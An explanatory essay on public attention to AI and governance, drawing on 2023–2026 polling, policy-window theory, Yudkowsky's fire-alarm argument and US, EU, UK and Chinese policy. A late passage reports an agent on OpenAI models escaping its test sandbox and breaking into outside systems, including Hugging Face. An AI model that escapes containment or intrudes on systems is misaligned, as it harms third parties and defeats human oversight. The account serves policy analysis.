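# Public attention to AI before transformative AI: does it help or hurt governance?

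## What does it mean for attention to arrive before the technology?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a research field since the 1950s, but for most of that time few people outside universities and technology companies followed it closely. That changed after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try in a web browser. Within a year, heads of government were giving speeches about AI. The technology had so far had very little effect on the economy, so the public argument about how to govern very powerful AI began before such AI existed.

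It is unclear whether early attention helps governance. A country that starts debating AI early has more time to write good laws. But it may write bad ones because nobody yet knows what the finished technology will look like, or it may lose interest before the laws are needed.

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted a term that did not depend on whether machines think as people do. An AI that could only do science would qualify if its discoveries changed the world that much.

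### Fearing AI and voting on something else

Opinion polls measure two kinds of attention, and one can change without the other. Concern is how worried people say they are about AI. Salience is how much AI matters to them compared with other issues, for instance when they vote or name the country's main problem. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers, explains that people have limited time and mental energy, so a pandemic can draw voters' attention away from immigration without changing their views on it.

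A voter might sincerely tell a pollster that AI will probably end badly for humanity and still vote on rent and hospitals. Her rent has gone up, her mother needs an operation, and neither candidate in her district has mentioned AI.

Many American voters are like her. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two top issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% both thought it likely and ranked AI that high. Most of the 6% must therefore prioritize AI for other reasons, presumably more immediate ones.

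Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives, and then opinion can move quickly. He compared this with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

The same gap appeared in the autumn. An AP-NORC poll reported in early October found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026). In a Gallup poll three weeks later, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad, 2026). AI can still affect elections indirectly, through related issues such as data centers. In the CBS News (2026) exit poll for Ohio's Senate race, voters who opposed data centers in their community favored the winner, Sherrod Brown, though many of them may have preferred him anyway.

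Salience is hard to measure, and some of the gap depends on how the question is asked. Asking for someone's top two issues forces a choice, which keeps newer issues low. Asking people to rate each issue separately can overstate salience, because a respondent can call everything very important. An issue with low salience can still matter politically. Good Authority describes "issue publics", small groups who care intensely about one subject, give money, write to officials and sometimes block measures that most people support. An AI issue public of a few percent could matter a good deal.

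### Windows and the events that open them

Concern alone seldom produces a law. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises a standard account of what else is needed, which the political scientist John Kingdon set out in a 1984 book. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently: problems that might get officials' attention, policy ideas developed by people inside and outside government, and politics, such as who holds power and the public mood. Now and then the streams can join, in an often brief moment called a policy window. Kingdon called the people who spend years on a proposal and then use that moment to attach it to a problem "policy entrepreneurs". For AI, this would require a danger that officials recognise, a bill that somebody has already drafted, and enough votes, all in the same few months.

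A focusing event can open a policy window. Kingdon used the term loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it. Under his definition, as set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at practically the same time. The model case is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Many events have no such effect. School shootings in the United States, for example, take over the agenda but seldom change the law.

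ChatGPT was a focusing event by Kingdon's loose definition, since it was a symbol that caught on and officials could try it for themselves. It fits Birkland's definition poorly. The release was sudden and everyone heard about it at the same time, but it had no victims in a definable place, only hints of harms to come. DeLeo and colleagues similarly concluded that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, because it came on slowly and experts had expected it, yet the pandemic still dominated Congress and the news. So an event can draw enormous attention without the sharp, local harm and clear blame of an oil spill, and that attention may affect legislators differently.

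### Before, with or after

Mass attention could come before transformative AI, along with it, or after it, and lawmakers would be in a different position in each case.

If public attention arrives before the technology, policymakers have time, possibly many years, but they lack information. They must write rules for systems nobody has built, and the pressure on them is usually weak because few voters can point to a harm.

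If attention arrives with the systems, legislators can study actual systems and accidents, and frightened voters will push them hard to act. But it may leave them too little time. Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, introduced the idea of a "risk awareness moment", the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is high enough to make extreme countermeasures possible. He noted that some plausible triggers, such as an AI that causes a real disaster or simply looks very powerful, require capable systems. Such systems might be close to ones that could cause an existential catastrophe, and many of the measures experts favor are slow to put in place.

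If attention comes after the technology, people know what it does and the demand for action is overwhelming, but it is too late to shape its arrival. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons this way, from the headlines about Hiroshima. Guest thought a very fast jump in AI ability could leave the public no time to change its mind.

This account favors early attention, but Guest was less sure. Raising the alarm sooner might speed up the race to build powerful AI or advertise the technology to reckless people, and the effort might do more good elsewhere. Alarm is also not enough by itself, because governments that fully understand the danger can still fail to reach a deal with rivals or decide that the benefits are worth the risk.

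A country's attention to AI might also rise, fade, and rise again when transformative systems appear. In that case the early wave matters mostly for what it leaves behind, which could be a working agency and a tested law, or a public jaded by earlier claims about AI.

### The fire alarm that was never going to ring

For years, many of the people most worried about AI expected attention to come too late. The best-known argument for this view is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to his new essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

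Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 psychology experiment. Bibb Latané and John Darley sat students in a room with a questionnaire and let smoke in. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. In a group, each person tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same.

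Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm solves this problem even though it isn't good evidence of fire. Most alarms are false, and smoke under a door is a better sign. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

He then argued that AGI would have no such alarm, partly because even insiders misjudge how near a technology is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People can also explain away any milestone. The main lesson of the computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov was that chess needed less general intelligence than people had supposed. Yudkowsky took the program AlphaGo's later victory at Go more seriously, but he granted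 that anyone could explain it away in the same way. The smoke was "always going to be arguable". He argued that if a general panic did come, its timing would be a coincidence, a Hollywood film would set it off, and it would focus on fairly trivial dangers.

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause on building systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, and it had 1,404 signatures when Guest wrote about it. In May leading AI scientists signed a statement that put extinction from AI among the world's major risks. By early November President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety and Britain had hosted an international summit on the subject. People were reacting to the products, not to a film. Yudkowsky had imagined sceptics near the very end still scoffing that no AI could hold "a truly sensible conversation with a human", yet a machine that seemed able to do so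 got the public's attention.

Many readers took Yudkowsky's argument to mean that people in general would pay little attention to AI. That expectation did badly, and by the end of 2023 some people in the same circles were predicting that substantial regulation would come by default. His narrower claim, that no sign would produce agreement that it is time to act, has held up much better. If 27% of voters think extinction is likely, most do not, and a person who treats AI as an emergency can still look foolish to others. Yudkowsky was also mainly addressing people who might work on making AGI safe but kept putting it off, and a burst of news coverage does not show whether they stopped delaying.

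One reader of the essay objected that people leave the building when an alarm sounds partly because schools have drilled them to do it. If so, preparation may matter as much as a clear signal, including for legislatures. This is close to Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready before the policy window opens.

### Where AI stands, and why "early" is open to dispute

As of December 2026, frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can work for long stretches as agents that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in November they helped resolve the Riemann hypothesis. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. More than a billion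 people use AI.

Karnofsky gave more concrete tests for whether the transformation has happened, and meeting any one of them would be enough. The easiest to apply is whether AI can do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half its wages. AI cannot do this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a human professional on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance work. That score is high, but these projects are done at a computer, and much of the world's work is farming, building, driving and looking after people.

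Karnofsky's other tests are harder to apply. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a new industrial revolution. AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would also qualify if it drove such a transition itself. Both tests depend on how things turn out, so AI could pass the first years before anyone could tell.

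The short definition is also hard to interpret. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, wrote that most people who encounter it misunderstand it. A comparison of definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) leaves it unclear what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. That revolution took generations, and a person living through its first decades could reasonably have denied that it was happening. Someone who looks at mathematics in late 2026 may say that the transition has begun and that attention came just before it or alongside it. Attention still looks early if we consider farms, hospitals and building sites instead, though forecasts of how early differ by decades. The second view is better for now because Karnofsky's term refers to changes to society as a whole, but the gap between attention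 and transformation is closing much faster than it was in 2023.

Early attention could affect governance in four main ways:

- It may open policy windows before a disaster does, giving governments time to pass laws and build agencies while those can still make a difference.
- It may produce premature rules, written before anyone understands the target well enough, which miss the main danger or soon need rewriting.
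- It may wear out its audience, through alarm fatigue when the predicted harm does not follow the warnings, or through a hype backlash when disappointing products lead people to doubt AI's power and so its dangers.
- It may settle on lesser dangers, or rouse opponents and split the parties, so that the pressure on lawmakers is real but pushes them the wrong way or in several directions at once.

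## How much does the public care about AI, and since when?

All four effects depend on the public paying attention, and polls differ widely on whether it does. Americans became much more worried about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, and about half have been more concerned than excited ever since. Yet in July 2026 fewer than one in a hundred named technology as the country's most important problem. In October about a third counted AI among the issues that mattered most to their vote, but that is a much lower bar than naming it as the single most important problem.

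### One jump, in 2023

The clearest record of concern comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives all six readings. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% in the next poll, held from 31 July to 6 August 2023. It has stayed close to that level since, at 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The 2026 poll surveyed 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points.

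Fourteen of the 15 points gained since 2021 came between two consecutive polls less than eight months apart. Later changes are too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

The December 2022 poll took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and concern had hardly moved. Americans apparently needed some months of using the chatbot or hearing about it before they became more concerned. But those months also brought GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause and the scientists' statement on extinction, so two polls can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warnings.

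A change of method does not explain the jump, because the polls on either side of it used the same wording and Pew ran both entirely online. Pew's 2021 question was longer and described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognising speech, but it produced almost the same result as the shorter question a year later. Pew began adding some telephone interviews only after June 2024, when the jump was already over.

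Most of the newly worried seem to have previously felt equally concerned and excited. That group's share fell from 46% to 36% between those two polls, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%, and then to 9% by June 2026.

Pew's question measures which feeling is stronger, but not how strong it is. Someone who was slightly uneasy about AI in 2023 and is now terrified of it would give the same answer both times, so fear could have grown a lot even though the results have been flat since 2023. The phrase "daily life" may also lead people to think of chatbots and customer service, and someone who likes those could still worry about what more powerful systems will do.

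### Younger adults caught up later

Age groups have also moved in opposite directions within the flat total. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the series down by age. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 29% in December 2022 to 42% in 2023, slipped to 39% in 2024, then rose to 47% and, in June 2026, to 55%, the first time a majority gave this answer. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share rose more in 2023, from 43% to 59%, but it has fallen in every poll since and is now 47%.

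The decline among people in their fifties and early sixties might be an early sign of alarm fatigue, or they might just have got used to the products. Most adults under 30 say they use chatbots, but familiarity hasn't reassured them. They are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as to say they help it.

Concern about jobs may explain the change. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in August 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

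But expecting job losses does not reliably make people more concerned overall. The share of those aged 50 to 64 who were pessimistic about jobs also rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while their general concern fell by nine points. Perhaps many of them, unlike younger workers, expect to retire before the losses happen.

Polls differ on which age group is most worried about AI. In Pew's figures, people aged 65 and over, at 59%, are still slightly ahead of the under-30s. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, October 2026). But AP-NORC asked about AI's speed and the government's priorities, while Pew asked about a balance of feelings.

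### Hardly anyone names AI without a prompt

Polls that measure salience give very different results. Every month the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list of answers, and sorts the replies into categories. Gallup (2026) surveyed 1,200 adults by telephone between 1 and 19 July. The most common answers were the government or poor leadership (28%), immigration (12%), the economy in general (11%) and the cost of living (11%).

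Gallup's closest category to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". From January to July 2026, less than 0.5% of respondents gave an answer in that category in every month except April, when the figure was 1%. The April increase was small, since a handful of people in a sample of 1,200 can move the rounded figure from 0% to 1%.

Gallup may count some worries about AI under other categories. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern with AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. If he had told a Gallup interviewer that the country's biggest problem was jobs, Gallup would presumably have counted him under unemployment. But only 1% to 3% of respondents were in that category in any month, including those worried about unemployment for reasons other than AI.

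Gallup's question is a very strict test, and a candidate can still lose an election over an issue that scores this low. In the same July poll, abortion drew 1%, the environment, pollution and climate change together drew 1%, and guns drew less than 1%, yet all of these issues have large organised movements behind them.

Technology is not among the leading answers outside the United States either. In *The World's Most Important Problem*, Gallup (2026) asked people in 107 countries a similar question, and the most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety, though Gallup's announcement listed technological disruption among the pressures on governments. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between March and October 2025, so the study does not capture any changes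 since then.

When pollsters do offer a list of issues, AI appears but ranks low. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck based on surveys from December 2025 to March 2026, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues. It also shows that AI gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

That is the best evidence that salience has been growing. It should carry some weight, because Gallup's question is too coarse to detect growth in an issue that few people name. If the share of Americans who put technology first had doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, Gallup's published figures would look the same. But an issue that starts near the bottom has plenty of room to climb, and the slides don't show how far AI climbed. Blue Rose also tests campaign messages for Democrats, and it uses the slides to argue for talking about AI.

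In The Argument's poll of registered voters, which Jain described, 6% put AI among their top two issues in late May and early June 2026. That share is small, but much larger than the one Gallup found. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to raise AI's salience. Jain said that anyone who claimed to know the political implications of AI was lying.

### The autumn of 2026

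Public warnings about rogue AI agents drew a lot of notice in September 2026, and several pollsters ran surveys soon afterwards. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

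These numbers are high, but it is less clear that they have risen. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing worry, based on a poll from 18 to 21 September. The share calling AI's risks "very serious" ranged from 29% of Republicans to 53% of Democrats. On a broader question, Quinnipiac found little change between March and September, when 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

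Most Americans probably already thought AI was advancing too fast at the start of the year. Blue Rose found in January that 57% held this view, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's survey eight months later. But 15% of Blue Rose's respondents said they were not sure, while almost all of AP-NORC's respondents chose one of its three answers. Among Blue Rose's respondents who gave an opinion, 67% said "too fast", slightly more than in AP-NORC's survey. The two organisations also recruit their respondents differently, so the difference between 57% and 64% may not reflect a change in opinion.

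People who were already worried may still have become more worried. Neither Quinnipiac's question about harm and good nor Pew's question about concern and excitement would measure that.

In October 2026 polling, AI ranked well below the cost of living among voters' priorities. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, in which 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war. *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reported that about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for Congress. About as many wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and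 twice as many gave high priority to lowering the cost of living.

The 6% in June and the 35% in October aren't comparable, because the two polls asked different questions. The Argument counted only people's top two issues, while AP-NORC let respondents name as many as they liked. The October figures do show that AI is a second-rank issue, well behind prices and the war, but they can't show whether September's warnings moved it up.

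### How the question makes the answer

The Iran war appears in three of these polls, and the results show how much the format matters. In July, 3% of Americans told Gallup without prompting that war in the Middle East was the country's most important problem. In October, EconoTimes reported, 47% of registered voters told Gallup that the situation in Iran was extremely important to their vote for Congress, and 64% of adults included the war among the most important issues in AP-NORC's survey. Some people may have changed their minds in three months. But there was a similar gap for the cost of living, with 11% on Gallup's open question and 84% in AP-NORC's survey, and Americans were certainly already aware of prices in July.

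The switch from an open question to a list could therefore explain most of AI's rise from under 1% to 35%. People answering an open question usually name only the one or two issues already on their minds. A list reminds them of others, and unless the pollster limits their choices, they can add AI without dropping grocery prices or hospitals.

| Question | Poll | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
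| What is the country's most important problem? (no list) | Gallup, July 2026 | Under 0.5% (technology) | Salience |
| Which two issues matter most to you? | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% | Salience |
| Which issues are among the most important in your vote? (no limit) | AP-NORC in EconoTimes, October 2026 | 35% | Salience, loosely |
| Should new AI laws be a high priority for Congress? | AP-NORC in Sanders and Catalini, October 2026 | About 40% | Salience, loosely |
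| Is AI developing too fast? | AP-NORC in Labow, September 2026 | 64% | Concern |
| Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% | Concern |

Measures of concern are just as sensitive to wording. The Argument found that 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, while Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty doesn't think it likely but has good reason to be concerned. A headline could fairly say either that most Americans fear AI could end humanity or that most don't expect it to.

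Poll results also depend on how many answers people can choose from. In the same week that 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do. In that poll, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated and 47% chose slowing down, so 77% wanted at least a slowdown. Given AP-NORC's figure, some of them presumably did not think AI was developing too fast. Many people pick a moderate option when they see one, and slowing down sounds moderate when stopping is also on the list.

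In March 2026, 52% of Blue Rose's respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned when the question specified AI as the cause. As a forecast, the second figure should not be higher, because losing a job to AI is only one way of losing a job. The difference is small, but it suggests that naming a vivid cause makes the same loss easier to imagine, and that some of the concern in AI polls therefore comes from the mention of AI itself.

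In January, Blue Rose also asked 8,559 people two questions about optimism. On the "future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. On its "long-term impact" on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. The word "development" perhaps leads people to think about whether the technology will improve, which many of them expect. Far more people were unsure about the impact on society, at 29%. Depending on which question a pollster asked, the public would appear either evenly split or pessimistic by two to one.

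Polls find the highest numbers when they ask whether people support a rule. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The second question is better because it mentions a drawback. But that drawback falls on companies that most respondents don't trust, and respondents didn't have to choose between the standards and another policy. When AP-NORC asked which things Congress should treat as high priorities, only about four in ten chose new AI laws, which suggests that roughly half of the supporters don't consider the matter urgent.

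Showing that the mass public is paying attention to AI requires evidence that people think of it unprompted or put it ahead of something else. By Gallup's test almost nobody did in the first seven months of 2026, and by The Argument's test about one voter in seventeen did. AP-NORC's 35% shows only that a large minority will agree that AI matters to their vote when a pollster brings it up. The concern figures show that most Americans have formed an opinion about AI, mostly a wary one. In Pew's series, that change came in 2023, and later among the young.

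In 2026, a legislator who voted to regulate AI could expect most of her constituents to approve, but few were likely to hold it against her if she did nothing.

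## What did governments do as attention rose and fell?

When voters worry about AI but seldom base their votes on it, officials are largely free to act or not. In 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release, the United States, Britain, the European Union and China all took major action on AI. The American government reversed course in 2025, though public concern had not fallen, and began moving back toward its earlier approach in 2026.

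Researchers have counted news coverage of AI over separate periods and by different methods. Their figures can show when attention rose or fell within a period, but not whether it was higher in the autumn of 2026 than in the spring of 2023.

### Eleven months from a chatbot to an executive order

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the mainstream media took about eight weeks to cover it heavily. Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine about the press, counted articles about chatbots. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the count peaked on 7 and 8 February 2023, when Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine Bing just after Google had unveiled a rival, and then stayed well above its earlier level. The magazine also found that American television stations began to air chatbot stories nearly every day in early 2023. Business channels covered them more than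 cable news did, so much of the early attention was probably about products and money.

The warnings came after that peak. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter calling for a pause. The signatories, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company announced a pause and no government imposed one. Italy's privacy regulator did block ChatGPT at the end of March, but because of how it handled personal data. OpenAI restored the service there four weeks later.

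On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence call for the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of the top American laboratories (AFP, *Doomsday tech*, 2026). The statement contained no policy proposals, which probably made it easier for company leaders to sign.

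Between the two, on 16 May, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of six hearings on AI oversight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the senators that the government should license the most powerful models. Other hearings covered journalism and election deepfakes, and former insiders at AI companies testified at the last one, on 17 September 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, counted 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and she argues that their stories about AI made some kinds of regulation look impossible or even un-American. Her description fits the July 2023 hearing less well, because the witnesses included not only Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but also Bengio and Stuart Russell, two academics who wanted much stricter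 rules.

The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing law on 8 September 2023, but Congress did not pass it. Members introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and none became law, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, whose count comes from the Brennan Center for Justice.

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made voluntary commitments. The companies promised, among other things, to let outside experts test their models before release and to guard the files that make up a trained model. The commitments did not require Congress to act, and nobody could fine a company for breaking them. Eight more companies joined in September.

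President Biden went further on 30 October, when he signed Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a very large model and to share their safety test results. These requirements applied above a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of calculation used in training. Biden set it at 10^26 operations, probably more than any developer had used at that point. The order also gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, from addressing discrimination to handling visas for AI researchers. It did not require companies to get permission to release a model, and any later president could cancel it without Congress.

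Britain concentrated on diplomacy. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI safety summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. At home, Sunak's government left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law.

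The EU began drafting its AI Act in 2021 and later had to fit generative models into it in a hurry, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Negotiators agreed on a text on 8 December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

China also acted before ChatGPT was released. Its regulators issued rules on deepfakes and other generated media on 25 November 2022, five days before the chatbot appeared. They published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final, binding version took effect four months later, on 15 August. Companies that offered chatbots to the Chinese public had to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and keep the output in line with "core socialist values". Officials were mostly worried about what chatbots might tell people, not about losing control of them.

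The first wave of government activity was still going in May 2024, when sixteen companies promised at a second summit, in Seoul, to publish plans for handling severe risks.

### Washington reverses course in 2025

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 news headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, found that AI coverage jumped in October 2024 and January 2025 and had gradually declined by mid-2025. Most headlines were neutral to positive in tone.

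Programmers, at least, did not lose interest. Zach Perkel, who works at the AI firm Fractal, tracked which stories reached the top ten on Hacker News, a forum popular with software developers. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* reported that he found AI stories at their highest level yet in August 2025, about ten times the early 2019 level. AI may have faded a little from general news as it came to dominate specialist news, so it is hard to say that attention fell overall.

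The American reversal came at a peak in coverage. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it took effect. Three days later he signed a new order in which he called for American dominance in AI and asked for a plan to secure it. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform the previous July. The order ended because the president changed, and there is little sign that a loss of public interest played a part.

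The change soon affected diplomacy. At the third summit in the series, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government complained that the statement did not cover national security adequately. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Keir Starmer's government had said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025.

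The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), the plan promoted faster permits for infrastructure, fewer regulatory obstacles and exports of American AI. It still addressed safety in part, directing the government to test frontier models for dangers to national security.

Other governments kept adding rules. The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, ten days after the Action Plan. In November, however, the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the law. China's requirement that companies label AI-generated content took effect on 1 September. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation in July.

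Congress passed little AI legislation, and none that bound the developers of frontier models. The law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one enacted law in its selective tracker of federal AI bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 19 May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. In December Congress also passed its annual defence bill, with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press.

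With no federal AI law in place, states wrote their own, and the Trump administration tried to stop them. In July 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and to consider withholding some broadband money from the states that had them. It asked for a draft federal law that would override (preempt) state laws on the same subject. An executive order cannot strike down a state law, so existing ones stayed in force. Members of both chambers of Congress responded with bills to void the order, according to Legisletter, a site that tracks legislation.

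### New models and a rogue agent, January to August 2026

California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump's order. In March the White House released its outline for a national policy.

Federal activity picked up well before the public alarm of September. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described "an unusually active few weeks" around the start of June. The Illinois legislature passed a safety bill for frontier models, and Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June, the day after Trump's order. The blueprint proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would take over rules the states had already written. Altman met congressional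 leaders the same week.

On 4 June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) called it a major step but said it faced a difficult path because the White House was sceptical of strict requirements. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

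Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks had motivated her to support the bill. Rep. Lieu's office said that the Commerce Department had also used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking skills. If so, this was a far more forceful step than anything in Biden's order, though Anthropic was releasing successors to both models by November.

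During a test in July, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and broke into several outside systems, including one belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test.

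Bills followed within days. Senator Mark Warner introduced one on 21 July to set up testing of frontier models before release. Two days later Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into a formal bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees. According to Rep. Obernolte's office, it required transparency and independent assessments from companies that spend heavily on AI research. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring that developers always be able to shut their systems down. The incident cannot have prompted all of this, because work on the FRONTIER Act had begun seven weeks earlier, but it gave every sponsor an example.

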